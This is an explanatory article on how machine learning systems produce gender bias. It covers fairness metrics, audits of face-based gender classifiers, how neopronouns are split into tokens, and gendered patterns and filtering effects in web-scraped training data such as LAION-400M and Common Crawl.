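# How machine learning systems produce and reproduce gender bias

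## What gender bias in a machine learning system means

Gender bias in machine learning is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats or describes people by gender. In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, so programmers don't have to write out the rules. Banks use it to score loan applications, employers use it to sort CVs, and chatbots and image generators are built with it. Any of these systems can show a gender difference that nobody intended, and finding one does not settle whether it is wrong.

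### From past examples to decisions

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the example of an imaginary lender that wants to automate its loan decisions. The lender's team first picks a population, such as people in one state who have applied for a loan before, and collects records on a sample of them. Each record contains features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label showing whether the person repaid the loan. The label is the target variable, the quantity the model learns to predict. The team also has to clean the records, for example by filling in a missing credit history or grouping many job titles into a few broad categories. The team might then split 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for a final test.

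The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function assigns a penalty to each mistake, based on the model's prediction and the truth. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on the training examples. Nobody writes a rule about income or occupation. The parameters can pick up anything that lowers the loss, including the influence of a proxy, a recorded feature that carries information about gender even though the data contain no gender field.

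The model usually outputs a score, such as a 0.63 probability of repayment. Someone at the lender then chooses a decision threshold, the score above which an applicant gets the loan. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan without changing the model. The last step is deployment, when the lender uses the system on new applicants, who may not resemble the people in the old records.

Language models are trained in broadly the same way, on text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of writing, as *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) describes for systems such as GPT-2. This produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers, preferences or rewards.

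The right fix for a gender difference depends on which of these steps introduced it, as two hypothetical cases from Suresh and Guttag show. In the first, a medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She retrains it with records of more women who had heart attacks, and it gets better at detecting them. In the second, her co-worker trains a model to rate job applicants from their CVs, using past human ratings as the label, and it rates women as less suitable. Adding more women doesn't help, because the fault is in the ratings and the new records come with the same kind of ratings. The data is biased in both cases, but knowing only that isn't enough to choose a fix.

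### What systems record as gender

The word "gender" covers several things that often, but not always, match. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) separates sex, meaning bodily characteristics such as hormones and genetics, from gender identity, a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or some other gender. Perceived gender is what other people take a person's gender to be, and it depends on what they can see. A recruiter who has seen only the name Alex on an application might assume the applicant is a man, then perceive her as a woman when they meet.

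Which kind of gender data a study needs depends on what it measures. A recruiter skimming CVs reacts to the gender that a name suggests, so a study of discrimination at that stage needs perceived gender. Dong and Wang list self-reported identity as invalid for measuring discrimination by online recruiters but valid for measuring differences in wages.

Systems mostly do not record gender identity. Many have no gender field, for legal or privacy reasons, and analysts who need one guess it from names or photographs, which gives them perceived gender at best. Dong and Wang note that face-analysis systems in practice reduce gender to presentation, meaning clothing, cosmetics and other visible cues. Where a gender field exists, it nearly always has two values, usually labelled with words for sex. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) points out that people use "male" and "female", words for sex in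 any animal, to list genders as well. *FairSSL* (2025), a paper on fairer training methods, does this when it codes female subjects as 0 and male subjects as 1.

In one experiment in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), "gender" means the category that a language model assigns to a hypothetical writer based on stereotyped cues in the writing. This is also perceived gender, but attributed by a model rather than a person.

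### Bias as error and bias as wrong

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value, and a sample is biased if it contains too many or too few of some part of the population. Neither use implies a moral judgment. In a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, contrasted the statistical meaning with a less discussed one, the unequal effect that machine learning can have on different groups of people.

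A system can be free of statistical bias and still do harm. If a firm has always paid women less than men for the same work, a model that predicts its salaries without error has zero statistical bias, but using that model to set the firm's next offers continues the underpayment. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and stress that perfect measurement and sampling do not prevent it. A system can also treat genders differently in ways that few people would object to. Gendered Innovations' *Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, a guide hosted by Stanford University, accepts that a system for advertising clothes may use gender, but says job adverts need to be equally visible to everyone.

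Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language systems and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. About a third showed no apparent moral concern and focused on matters such as accuracy. Blodgett and colleagues argue that analysing bias already involves a value judgement, so researchers should state theirs. This criticism is fair when a paper goes straight from a measured gap to a claim of injustice. It applies less to a usage of "bias" that first establishes a difference and then asks whether it is unjust. That usage is also practical because it covers differences that favour women, about which judgements are likely to vary.

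When a difference harms people, the harm is usually classed as allocative or representational. Allocative harm occurs when a system denies a person or group a good such as a job, a loan or a job advert. Representational harm occurs when a system's output stereotypes, demeans, misnames or leaves out a group. A translation program that turns every doctor into "he" causes representational harm, even when it doesn't deny anyone a job.

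Researchers can easily mistake evidence of representational harm for evidence of allocative harm. Of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, were especially prone to measure a stereotype and then speculate about its effect on CV screening. Showing that effect requires testing the hiring system itself. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harm, such as stereotyping, as harmful in its own right, since language helps to keep social hierarchies in place.

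### Measuring a difference

Most tests for gender bias in decisions compare a few simple rates. Let G be a person's gender, let Y = 1 mean that the person is qualified, and let D = 1 mean that the system selects them. P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given". Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = woman) = P(D = 1 | G = man)

Equal true positive rates, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call equal opportunity, concern qualified people only:

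P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = woman) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = man)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 in each group are qualified. The system selects 30 men, of whom 28 are qualified, and 20 women, of whom 18 are qualified.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, out of all applicants | 30 of 100 (0.30) | 20 of 100 (0.20) | 10 points |
| Selected, out of the qualified | 28 of 40 (0.70) | 18 of 40 (0.45) | 25 points |
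| Selected, out of the unqualified | 2 of 60 (0.03) | 2 of 60 (0.03) | 0 points |
| Qualified, out of the selected | 28 of 30 (0.93) | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 3 points |

The same decisions can show a gap of anywhere from 0 to 25 points, depending on the measure. An employer who checks only whether the people it picked were qualified gets 93 percent against 90 and may well think the system is fine. That check leaves out the 22 qualified women the system turned away, against 12 qualified men. The selection rates also fail the "80% rule" from the legal literature, which Hardt and colleagues mention. Under that rule, the lower rate should be at least 0.8 of the higher one, and here it is 0.67.

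Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to demographic parity. The first is that an employer can satisfy it without being fair. In the example, adding ten unqualified women would bring both selection rates to 0.30, but the true positive rate for women would stay at 0.45. The second is that parity can rule out a perfectly accurate system. If 40 of the men and 20 of the women were qualified, a system that selected exactly those people would have a selection gap of 20 points. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that the two criteria can be incompatible, so choosing a measure involves deciding what fairness is.

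A weakness of equal opportunity is that it relies on the labels being correct. If whoever judged the applicants had overlooked ten more qualified women, and the system had rejected all ten, the real true positive rate for women would be 18 out of 50, or 0.36, but the rate calculated from the records would still be 0.45. Kusner and colleagues similarly argue that if the people in the training data never had equal opportunity, enforcing this criterion will not repair that.

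A paired audit works differently. The auditor gives the system two inputs alike in everything but the gender signal, typically one CV under two names, and compares the results. If s is the system's score and x is the rest of the CV, the gap for one pair is

s(x, woman's name) − s(x, man's name)

and the auditor averages it over many pairs. Counterfactual fairness, the criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed, is a more ambitious relative of this test. It requires the chance of each decision d to be the same in the actual world and in a world where the person's gender was different:

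P(D(g) = d | X = x, G = g) = P(D(g′) = d | X = x, G = g)

Here X stands for the person's other recorded features, and D(g′) is the decision the same person would have received had their gender been g′. If a woman's CV has a three-year gap for childcare, the paired audit leaves the gap in both copies. Kusner and colleagues would instead let everything that gender causes change along with gender, so they need a causal model of careers to work out whether she would have had the gap as a man. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness differently, as holding all other attributes constant, which is closer to the paired audit. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) insists that somebody first has to choose which alternative worlds to compare, and this applies to both definitions.

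The totals in the table are not enough to predict what a paired audit would find. If the system marks down career gaps and never reads names, swapping the names would not change its results, even though the differences of 10 and 25 points would remain.

### Where the bias comes from

In a 1996 article, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three types by origin, and later writers still use the division. They call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, which is stricter than the descriptive definition. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, like the human ratings in the CV model example. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and design choices. For instance, a loss function that averages mistakes over everybody gives little weight to mistakes about women if the dataset contains few women.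 Emergent bias appears only in use. Gendered Innovations gives the example of a program that bids for online advertising space and looks gender-neutral in testing, but may show its adverts unequally to men and women once it competes with advertisers who target by gender.

That last case fits badly with the usual way of talking about bias, as an attribute a model has, like its size. On that view, the bias is in the parameters once training ends, and a good enough test would find it wherever the model was used. The alternative view is that practice keeps producing bias, through the ways people record gender, choose labels, and train, test and use a system, with the parameters as only one ingredient. This resembles Judith Butler's account of gender performativity, in which repeated acts and norms produce gender itself. Evidence can help decide between the two views. When the wording, task and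 setting change, a model with fixed parameters should show roughly the same gender difference if bias is an attribute, but the difference could grow, disappear or even reverse if practice produces it.

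## How gender is turned into a data category

A formula such as P(D = 1 | G = woman) takes G, the person's gender, as given. In practice, people and software produce G in several steps, and each step discards information about the person.

### From a person to a number

Gender is often first recorded on a form. If a job application has two boxes, "male" and "female", the applicant can tick one or leave both blank. The form may not specify whether the boxes refer to bodily sex, legal status or identity, so two trans women with the same history could tick different boxes, and the employer would not know why. A non-binary applicant has no accurate answer. A third box or a free-text line keeps more information, but the answer is still not updated after the application unless somebody asks again.

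When people haven't given their gender on a form, somebody has to guess it. Software can look up a first name in a list that gives the percentages of people with that name who are women and men. If 70 percent of the people called Robin in a country are women, a program that picks the likelier gender records every Robin as a woman and gets the other 30 percent wrong. Pronouns in a biography are better evidence, but some non-binary people use "she" or "he". Voice software relies on pitch and other qualities of sound, which overlap between women and men, and photographs show only a person's appearance.

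Software that guesses gender usually learns from examples that people have labelled. An annotator looks at each face and picks a category, and if three annotators disagree, a majority vote removes the disagreement from the record. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues point out in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* that what facial analysis can do depends on the data available to train and test it. In its short guide *Machine Learning*, Gendered Innovations asks the makers of crowd-labelled data sets to publish details of the annotators and their instructions.

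Finally, a program converts the label into a number, perhaps 0 for female and 1 for male. A 1 then looks the same whether the person reported being male or an annotator hesitantly labeled them male. A third category can easily disappear at this step too, since a method written for zeros and ones can't represent it.

### Guessing gender from faces

Automatic gender recognition is software that assigns a gender to a person in a photograph or video. It typically finds the face, crops the image and passes it to a neural network trained on labelled faces. The network produces a score, which a threshold converts to "male" or "female". *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) describes gender classification as a frequent first-stage filter in face-analysis systems, which are used for purposes from border control to targeted advertising. In 2019, some ticket machines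 in Berlin used it to give women a discount for International Women's Day, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. A woman misclassified as a man would have suffered a small allocative harm by missing the discount.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known test of gender classifiers. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people in two existing collections of face images had lighter skin. They then built their own collection from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. In 2017, they ran the photographs through commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the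 Chinese company Face++.

| Faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, the share of "female" or "male" verdicts that are right. But its totals fit only if the figures are the share of each group that the classifier got wrong, which is how the table presents them.)

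A company that published only the bottom row could claim about 90 percent accuracy without disclosing that its product failed on up to a third of darker-skinned women. The European photos tended to be sharper, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, whose photos were of consistent quality and whose skin types varied most. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and no one else. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the result does not prove that skin colour itself was the cause. The researchers suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of displaying gender that were rare in the training data.

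A 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, summarised in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), found that the companies named in the study had since updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps in error rates, especially for darker-skinned women. In a later audit, *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), Microsoft's system identified the recorded gender in 98.22 percent of unaltered images. The audit still found disparities of nearly 3 percent for Microsoft and nearly 10 percent for Face++ on photographs of cricketers from the Global North.

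Free software can do much worse. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) compared gender classification on faces categorised as attractive and unattractive. DeepFace, an open-source program, scored 67.5 percent on "attractive" women and 21.22 percent on "unattractive" ones. Its error rate for Black women in the "unattractive" group was 85.86 percent. DeepFace seems to have learned to associate women with a narrow range of appearances. Adding more photographs of darker-skinned women to its training data would fix this only if the photographs also varied in other ways.

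### People outside the two labels

All of these error rates depend on someone's decision about which label is correct. In *Gender Shades*, annotators labeled each parliamentarian's gender from their name, title and appearance, so the correct label was perceived gender. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that two labels do not capture the complexities of gender or address transgender identities. They used two labels because the classifiers did, and they note that the companies never explained whether their products were meant to detect gender identity or biological sex.

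*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers from 30 years of research to see how researchers who built or used automatic gender recognition software had defined gender. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90 percent of the papers treated gender as binary, and more than 70 percent treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80 percent treated it as purely physical. Under these assumptions, a trans man's gender is either impossible or an error in the data.

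Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested how commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft classified gender in 2,450 Instagram photographs. The photographs' owners had tagged them with a gender, and the researchers used these tags as the correct answers. There were 350 photographs for each of seven tags, such as #woman, #transman and #nonbinary. University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) gives average accuracies of 98.3 percent for cisgender women and 97.6 percent for cisgender men. The services labelled trans men as women up to 38 percent of the time, and they misclassified every agender, genderqueer and non-binary person because they had no correct label available.

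Women scored slightly higher than men here, but this does not contradict *Gender Shades*, because the seven groups did not separate people by skin type. Better training photographs can reduce errors on darker-skinned women, and perhaps on trans men, but they can't reduce the 100 percent error rate, which comes from the list of permitted outputs. Scheuerman and colleagues would like companies to drop gender classification and use labels such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to SciTechDaily. Such labels avoid misnaming anyone, although an advertiser could still use "make-up" as a proxy for gender.

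### How rare pronouns break into pieces

Language models build text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which puts neopronouns at a disadvantage. Neopronouns are newer or revived pronouns, such as "xe" (with forms such as "xem" and "xir"), that some people use instead of "she", "he" or "they".

Many popular models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The letters of "her" soon become one token because the word is so common, but the vocabulary fills up before the letters of the much rarer pronoun "xem" are merged into one.

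Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, found that "xe" stayed whole in the vocabulary they studied, but "xem" became "x" and "em", and "xirself" became "x", "ir" and "self". The neopronoun forms they examined averaged 1.87 tokens each, compared with 1.20 for the forms of "he" and "she".

The split matters because a model stores one embedding per token. The embedding for "her" reflects a huge number of uses as a pronoun, while the one for "em" also reflects the unrelated words that contain it. The model has to learn from very few examples that "x" followed by "em" behaves like "her".

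Ovalle and colleagues gave small open models called Pythia a sentence that stated a person's pronouns, followed by a sentence with a gap for the pronoun. The smallest model chose the right pronoun in 96.8 percent of the "he" cases, 71.6 percent of the "she" cases and 0.7 percent of the "xe" cases. A model twenty times larger was right in only 0.3 percent of the "xe" cases. The models also had trouble treating "xe" as a pronoun, and between 85 and 95 percent of the time they ranked an ungrammatical version with a word such as "the" or "these" before "xe" above the correct one.

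Rarity alone might explain these failures, so the researchers tested the effect of splitting separately. They trained the smallest model further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced a tenth of the "he" and "she" pronouns with forms of "xe". Accuracy on "xe" rose to 14.5 percent with the original tokens and to 37.8 percent when each form had its own token. The best version, with more replacements, reached 58.4 percent. Splitting therefore causes part of the problem, but not all of it, because "xe" itself was never split and the models without this further training must have failed on it nearly every time too. Some versions also had a drawback. When the researchers updated only the embeddings, accuracy on "xe" reached 53.6 percent but accuracy on "he" fell from 96.8 to 85.0 percent.

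By mid-2025, stronger models could mostly handle neopronouns in short sentences. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran a gap-filling test similar to the one on which older models had averaged 7.6 percent for neopronouns. GPT-4o scored above 95 percent on all eight sets of neopronouns, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 92.9 and 100 percent. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 46.5 percent on "xe", but it also scored only 21.0 percent on "he", which suggests it had more trouble with the test format than with gender. When given a few worked examples, it scored 92.6 percent on "xe".

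Free writing is harder for models. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, asked 22 models to continue a text that had already used a person's pronouns. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, used those pronouns about 75 percent of the time, averaged across eleven sets of pronouns. When the prompt described someone without giving a pronoun, no model produced a neopronoun. The pattern is similar in German. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, found that seven models almost never chose the neopronouns "xier" and "en" unless the text had already used them, even after a gender-neutral noun. The same models were nearly perfect on "er" (he) and "sie" (she).

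Splitting pronouns into several tokens also affects what researchers measure. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how models keep track of pronouns but left out "xe", partly because neopronouns are rarely single tokens. A group that is rare in the training data can therefore be missing from the tests too.

### When a model fills in a missing gender

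A model can also add a gender to a text that doesn't specify one. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, tested for this with 640 English texts by 100 paid writers. Each text describes a person identified by name, job, title or family term, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. The collection is meant for testing long texts, but its texts average 66 words and are long only compared with the usual one-sentence test. In April 2025 the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text twice, once as journalism and once as comedy.

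When the original contained "he" or "she", the rewrites gave the person the wrong gender less than 5 percent of the time. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender that followed stereotypes, making nurses "she" and doctors "he". For nouns without a stereotyped gender, "he" was more common. One rewrite changed a salesperson to a salesman. Another said that Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "her husband" where the original said "the husband", apparently because the model associated a husband with a wife.

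Kotek and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to avoid the errors covered by existing tests, especially with job titles, and that this training has not carried over to other cases. Their results are consistent with that, but two models and two prompts are limited evidence. The study also left out neopronouns, partly because the models already handled "they" poorly.

A name can outweigh a pronoun when a model classifies a person's gender. Tang and colleagues gave models sentences containing a name and a pronoun and asked them to use the pronoun to decide whether the person was male, female or non-binary. When a name typically given to women appeared with "he", Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 41.7 percent of the time, while GPT-4o did so 98.2 percent of the time. The answer key is also flawed, because it counts everyone called "she" as female and everyone with a neopronoun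 as non-binary, although pronouns don't determine a person's gender identity.

### The case for and against binary labels

The practical case for binary labels is mostly about measurement. Official statistics on jobs and pay usually compare women with men, so data sets that use other categories are harder to compare with those statistics. Without any gender labels, nobody can calculate the gap in selection rates between women and men, so deleting the gender column makes unfairness harder to find. *Gender Shades* also depended on labels, and Buolamwini and Gebru write that an evaluation like theirs currently requires "reducing the construct of gender into defined classes".

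Bias is also hard to measure when a gender category contains few people. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are non-binary, one extra job offer raises their selection rate by ten percentage points, so one round of hiring is weak evidence of how the employer treats them. Publishing results for so few people can make individuals identifiable.

However, an audit with two labels cannot detect the harm that those labels cause. If Scheuerman and colleagues had sorted their photographs into women and men by appearance, their results would not have shown that the services failed completely on non-binary people. *Fairness through Feedback* adds that gender is a matter of self-identification, and that technical fixes to these systems have ignored the relationship between the classifier and the person it classifies. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) suggests that being mislabeled by a machine may be more insulting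 than being mislabeled by a stranger, because people think of computers as objective.

Guessed labels can also distort the bias measurements they are used for. In the earlier hiring example, the employer selected 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Suppose face software labels 35 of the women as men, roughly the worst error rate in *Gender Shades*, and the employer selected 7 of those 35. The records now show 37 of 135 "men" selected, or 27.4 percent, and 13 of 65 "women", or 20 percent. The measured gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 7.4, although the employer's decisions are the same.

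The need to measure disparities is a good reason to collect data on gender, but a weak reason to guess it from faces or offer only two options. An employer can ask people directly, let them decline to answer, and record more than two categories. Analysts can still compare women with men when official figures require it, and can combine several years of data to study smaller groups.

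## How training data carries gendered patterns

People often explain a model's gender bias by saying that the model mirrors society. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026), for example, traces the problem to training on "the data and records of a gender unequal world".

To find where a gendered pattern in training data comes from, researchers need to separate the world, the record and the sample. The world is what people do, such as how many women work as surgeons. The record is what people write, photograph or upload about it. The sample is the part of the record that developers collect and keep for training. Suppose women are 30 percent of a country's surgeons but only 15 of the 100 surgeons in its online photographs. If a filter then deletes the pictures of 5 of those women, women are 10 of the remaining 95 surgeons, or about 11 percent. A model that reproduced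 this sample perfectly would still underrepresent women among the country's surgeons.

### Four ways data can be gendered

A data set can be gendered in who appears in it, how often, in what roles and in what words.

One way to measure gendered patterns in training data is to count the women and men who appear in it. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that fewer than 18 percent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women.

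Counts of mentions or pictures measure how often women and men appear in training data, though a few famous people can account for many of them. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is a common source of training text, and matched names in the samples to a database of people. Women received about 21 percent of the mentions. The method finds only people with a Wikipedia page, so it misses most of the people that web pages describe. The gap is smaller in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label nearly 200 million people in the images, about 42 percent as male and 35 percent as female, with the rest unclear or mixed.

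Training data can link gender to roles, meaning what people are doing. In the text that Thaler and colleagues studied, 85 percent of the gendered references to homemakers were female. In LAION-400M, hockey and martial arts are associated mainly with men, while archaeology and traditional music are associated mainly with women.

Captions can also differ by gender, and in LAION-400M they are more negative for men. Men appear in images with crime-related captions 57 percent more often than their share of the dataset would predict. Among captions that are not neutral, 33 percent of those for pictures of men are negative, compared with 21 percent for pictures of women.

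Fixing one of these differences can leave the others in place or make them worse. For example, a developer could add pictures of women to LAION-400M until it had as many pictures of women as of men. If the new pictures came from beauty pageants, already one of the topics most strongly associated with white women in the dataset, the roles in which women and men appear would differ even more.

### Online images compared with the census

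For occupations, researchers can compare the gender patterns in data with those in the workforce, because governments count how many women and men do each job. For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues searched Google Images in August 2020 for 3,495 kinds of people, such as "nurse" and "neighbour", and collected the top 100 images for each. Three people judged the gender of each face. The researchers used the majority judgment to score each category from −1 (all faces female) to 1 (all faces male).

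The researchers also measured the gender associations of categories in text. They used word embeddings trained on more than 100 billion words of Google News to test whether a category such as "banker" was closer to words like "he" and "man" or "she" and "woman". They could match 685 occupations to 2019 US labour statistics.

| Source | Average score for 685 occupations | Equivalent share of men |
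|---|---|---|
| Google News text | 0.00 | not comparable |
| US labour statistics | 0.08 | 54% |
| Google Images | 0.15 | 57.5% |

(Each occupation counts equally here, however many people work in it, so 54 percent is not men's share of the workforce.)

The lean towards men was almost twice as large in the images as in the actual jobs. The text score is harder to interpret because it comes from distances between words, which the researchers rescaled so that the most male category scored 1 and the most female scored −1. A score of zero doesn't mean that half the people in the news were women. The researchers report that other ways of scaling gave similar results.

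The images were also more stereotyped than the text, with female-leaning categories more female and male-leaning ones more male. Most of the images came from personal blogs, businesses, news sites and stock photo sites, and Guilbeault and colleagues suspect that people's preference for familiar, typical pictures partly explains the stereotyping. Google selects the top 100 results from what people have uploaded, so these figures reflect both the uploads and Google's selection.

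To test whether such images affect beliefs, the researchers had 423 people in the United States search online. One group looked up occupations on Google Images, a second looked them up on Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation. The strength of these associations, from 0 to 1, was 0.06 higher in the image group than in either of the others, while the news and control groups did not differ. The average effect was small, but it was much larger for some occupations. For example, the news group gave "model" an average score of −0.32, and the image group gave it −0.62.

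In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from five large websites, including Google and YouTube, and found that women appeared younger than men. The gap also held among celebrities with known birth dates, so it does not depend on guessing ages from faces. Women in this group were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from IMDb and 3.27 years younger in pictures from Wikipedia. US census data show no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce from 2009 onwards.

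The celebrity figures are weak evidence of distortion, because film and television may really employ younger women. A better test compares Google Images results for ordinary occupations with the census. The census has no figures that combine age, gender and occupation, so the researchers compared whole industries. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but younger than men in Google Images.

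Text had the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, the more strongly a category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). Eight other language models gave similar results. When prompted in June 2024 to write 34,560 CVs for applicants with women's or men's names, GPT-4o mini, a newer OpenAI model, produced CVs in which the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model scored the CVs, older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

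In an experiment with 459 people, the control group guessed that workers in occupations they saw as female were 2.15 years younger than workers in occupations they saw as male. The gap was 0.84 years wider among people who had just found and uploaded pictures of the occupations. These participants chose their own pictures, so they were not randomly assigned to see a woman or a man. This result is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than the 2024 experiment, which mainly compared randomly assigned groups.

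### What filters remove

Developers usually filter the data they collect before training on it, and these filters can change the gender balance even when they don't use gender as a criterion. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested three common kinds of filter on English pages from Common Crawl. A word-list filter deletes every sentence that contains a listed word. A toxicity filter uses a classifier model to rate how offensive each sentence is and deletes those rated toxic. A quality filter uses a model trained to distinguish a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages, and deletes pages that are too unlike the trusted source.

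The table gives the share of mentions of people that five of the researchers' seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
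| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removes more mentions of women because most of its matches are sexual words, which web pages use more often around women. Among Western women, the word list and the other harm filters removed "pornographic actor" more than any other occupation. But the list matches words regardless of how they are used. One of its most frequent matches was "sex", so it would also delete a sentence about sex discrimination.

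Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters against harmful content systematically worsen women's underrepresentation. They are right about the direction, but the effect on the overall balance is small. By their figures, the word list lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5 to 21.2 percent, while the Reddit-based quality filter raises it to 24.7 percent. They give the quality filters little weight because those filters leave most of the toxic sentences in place. That is a good reason not to rely on quality filters for safety, but they still affect who is mentioned in the training data.

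Outsiders can rarely check this for a particular model. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters vaguely or not at all.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how removing explicit and graphic pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022, created or amplified bias. The filter reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the data by 14 percent and that of "man" by 6 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. When asked for "a CEO", a model trained on the unfiltered data drew more men than women, and one trained on the filtered data drew men almost exclusively.

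Other image filters favour women. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined a program that the makers of the LAION datasets used to rate how attractive images were and select the high scorers. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely to be rated highly, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to be removed. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that a filter based on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, was also more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people.

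### Image sets scraped from the web

LAION-400M and its larger successors became standard training data for image models, and researchers have audited them repeatedly. Girrbach and colleagues summarise two audits by Abeba Birhane and colleagues. The first, in 2023, found a significant amount of hateful content in captions from LAION-400M and the two-billion-pair LAION-2B. The second, in 2024, found more bias in models trained on the larger set, including a stronger tendency to label Black and Latino men as criminals.

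Girrbach and colleagues then measured how closely models follow the data. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, they calculated the share of women in LAION-400M images whose captions contained the word. They compared this with the share of women in pictures that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced for the same word. For CLIP, they compared it with how strongly the model associated each word with pictures of women and men. In a linear fit, the share of women in the LAION-400M images explained 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the models' gender bias from word to word.

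This is strong evidence that models learn which roles go with which gender from their training data, but it doesn't mean that 60 to 70 percent of the bias comes from the data. If the share of women in a model's images were 20 percentage points lower than in the data for every word, the line would still fit perfectly, because a uniform shift doesn't affect the measure. The Stable Diffusion result also relies on an assumption, since that model was trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to resemble LAION-400M.

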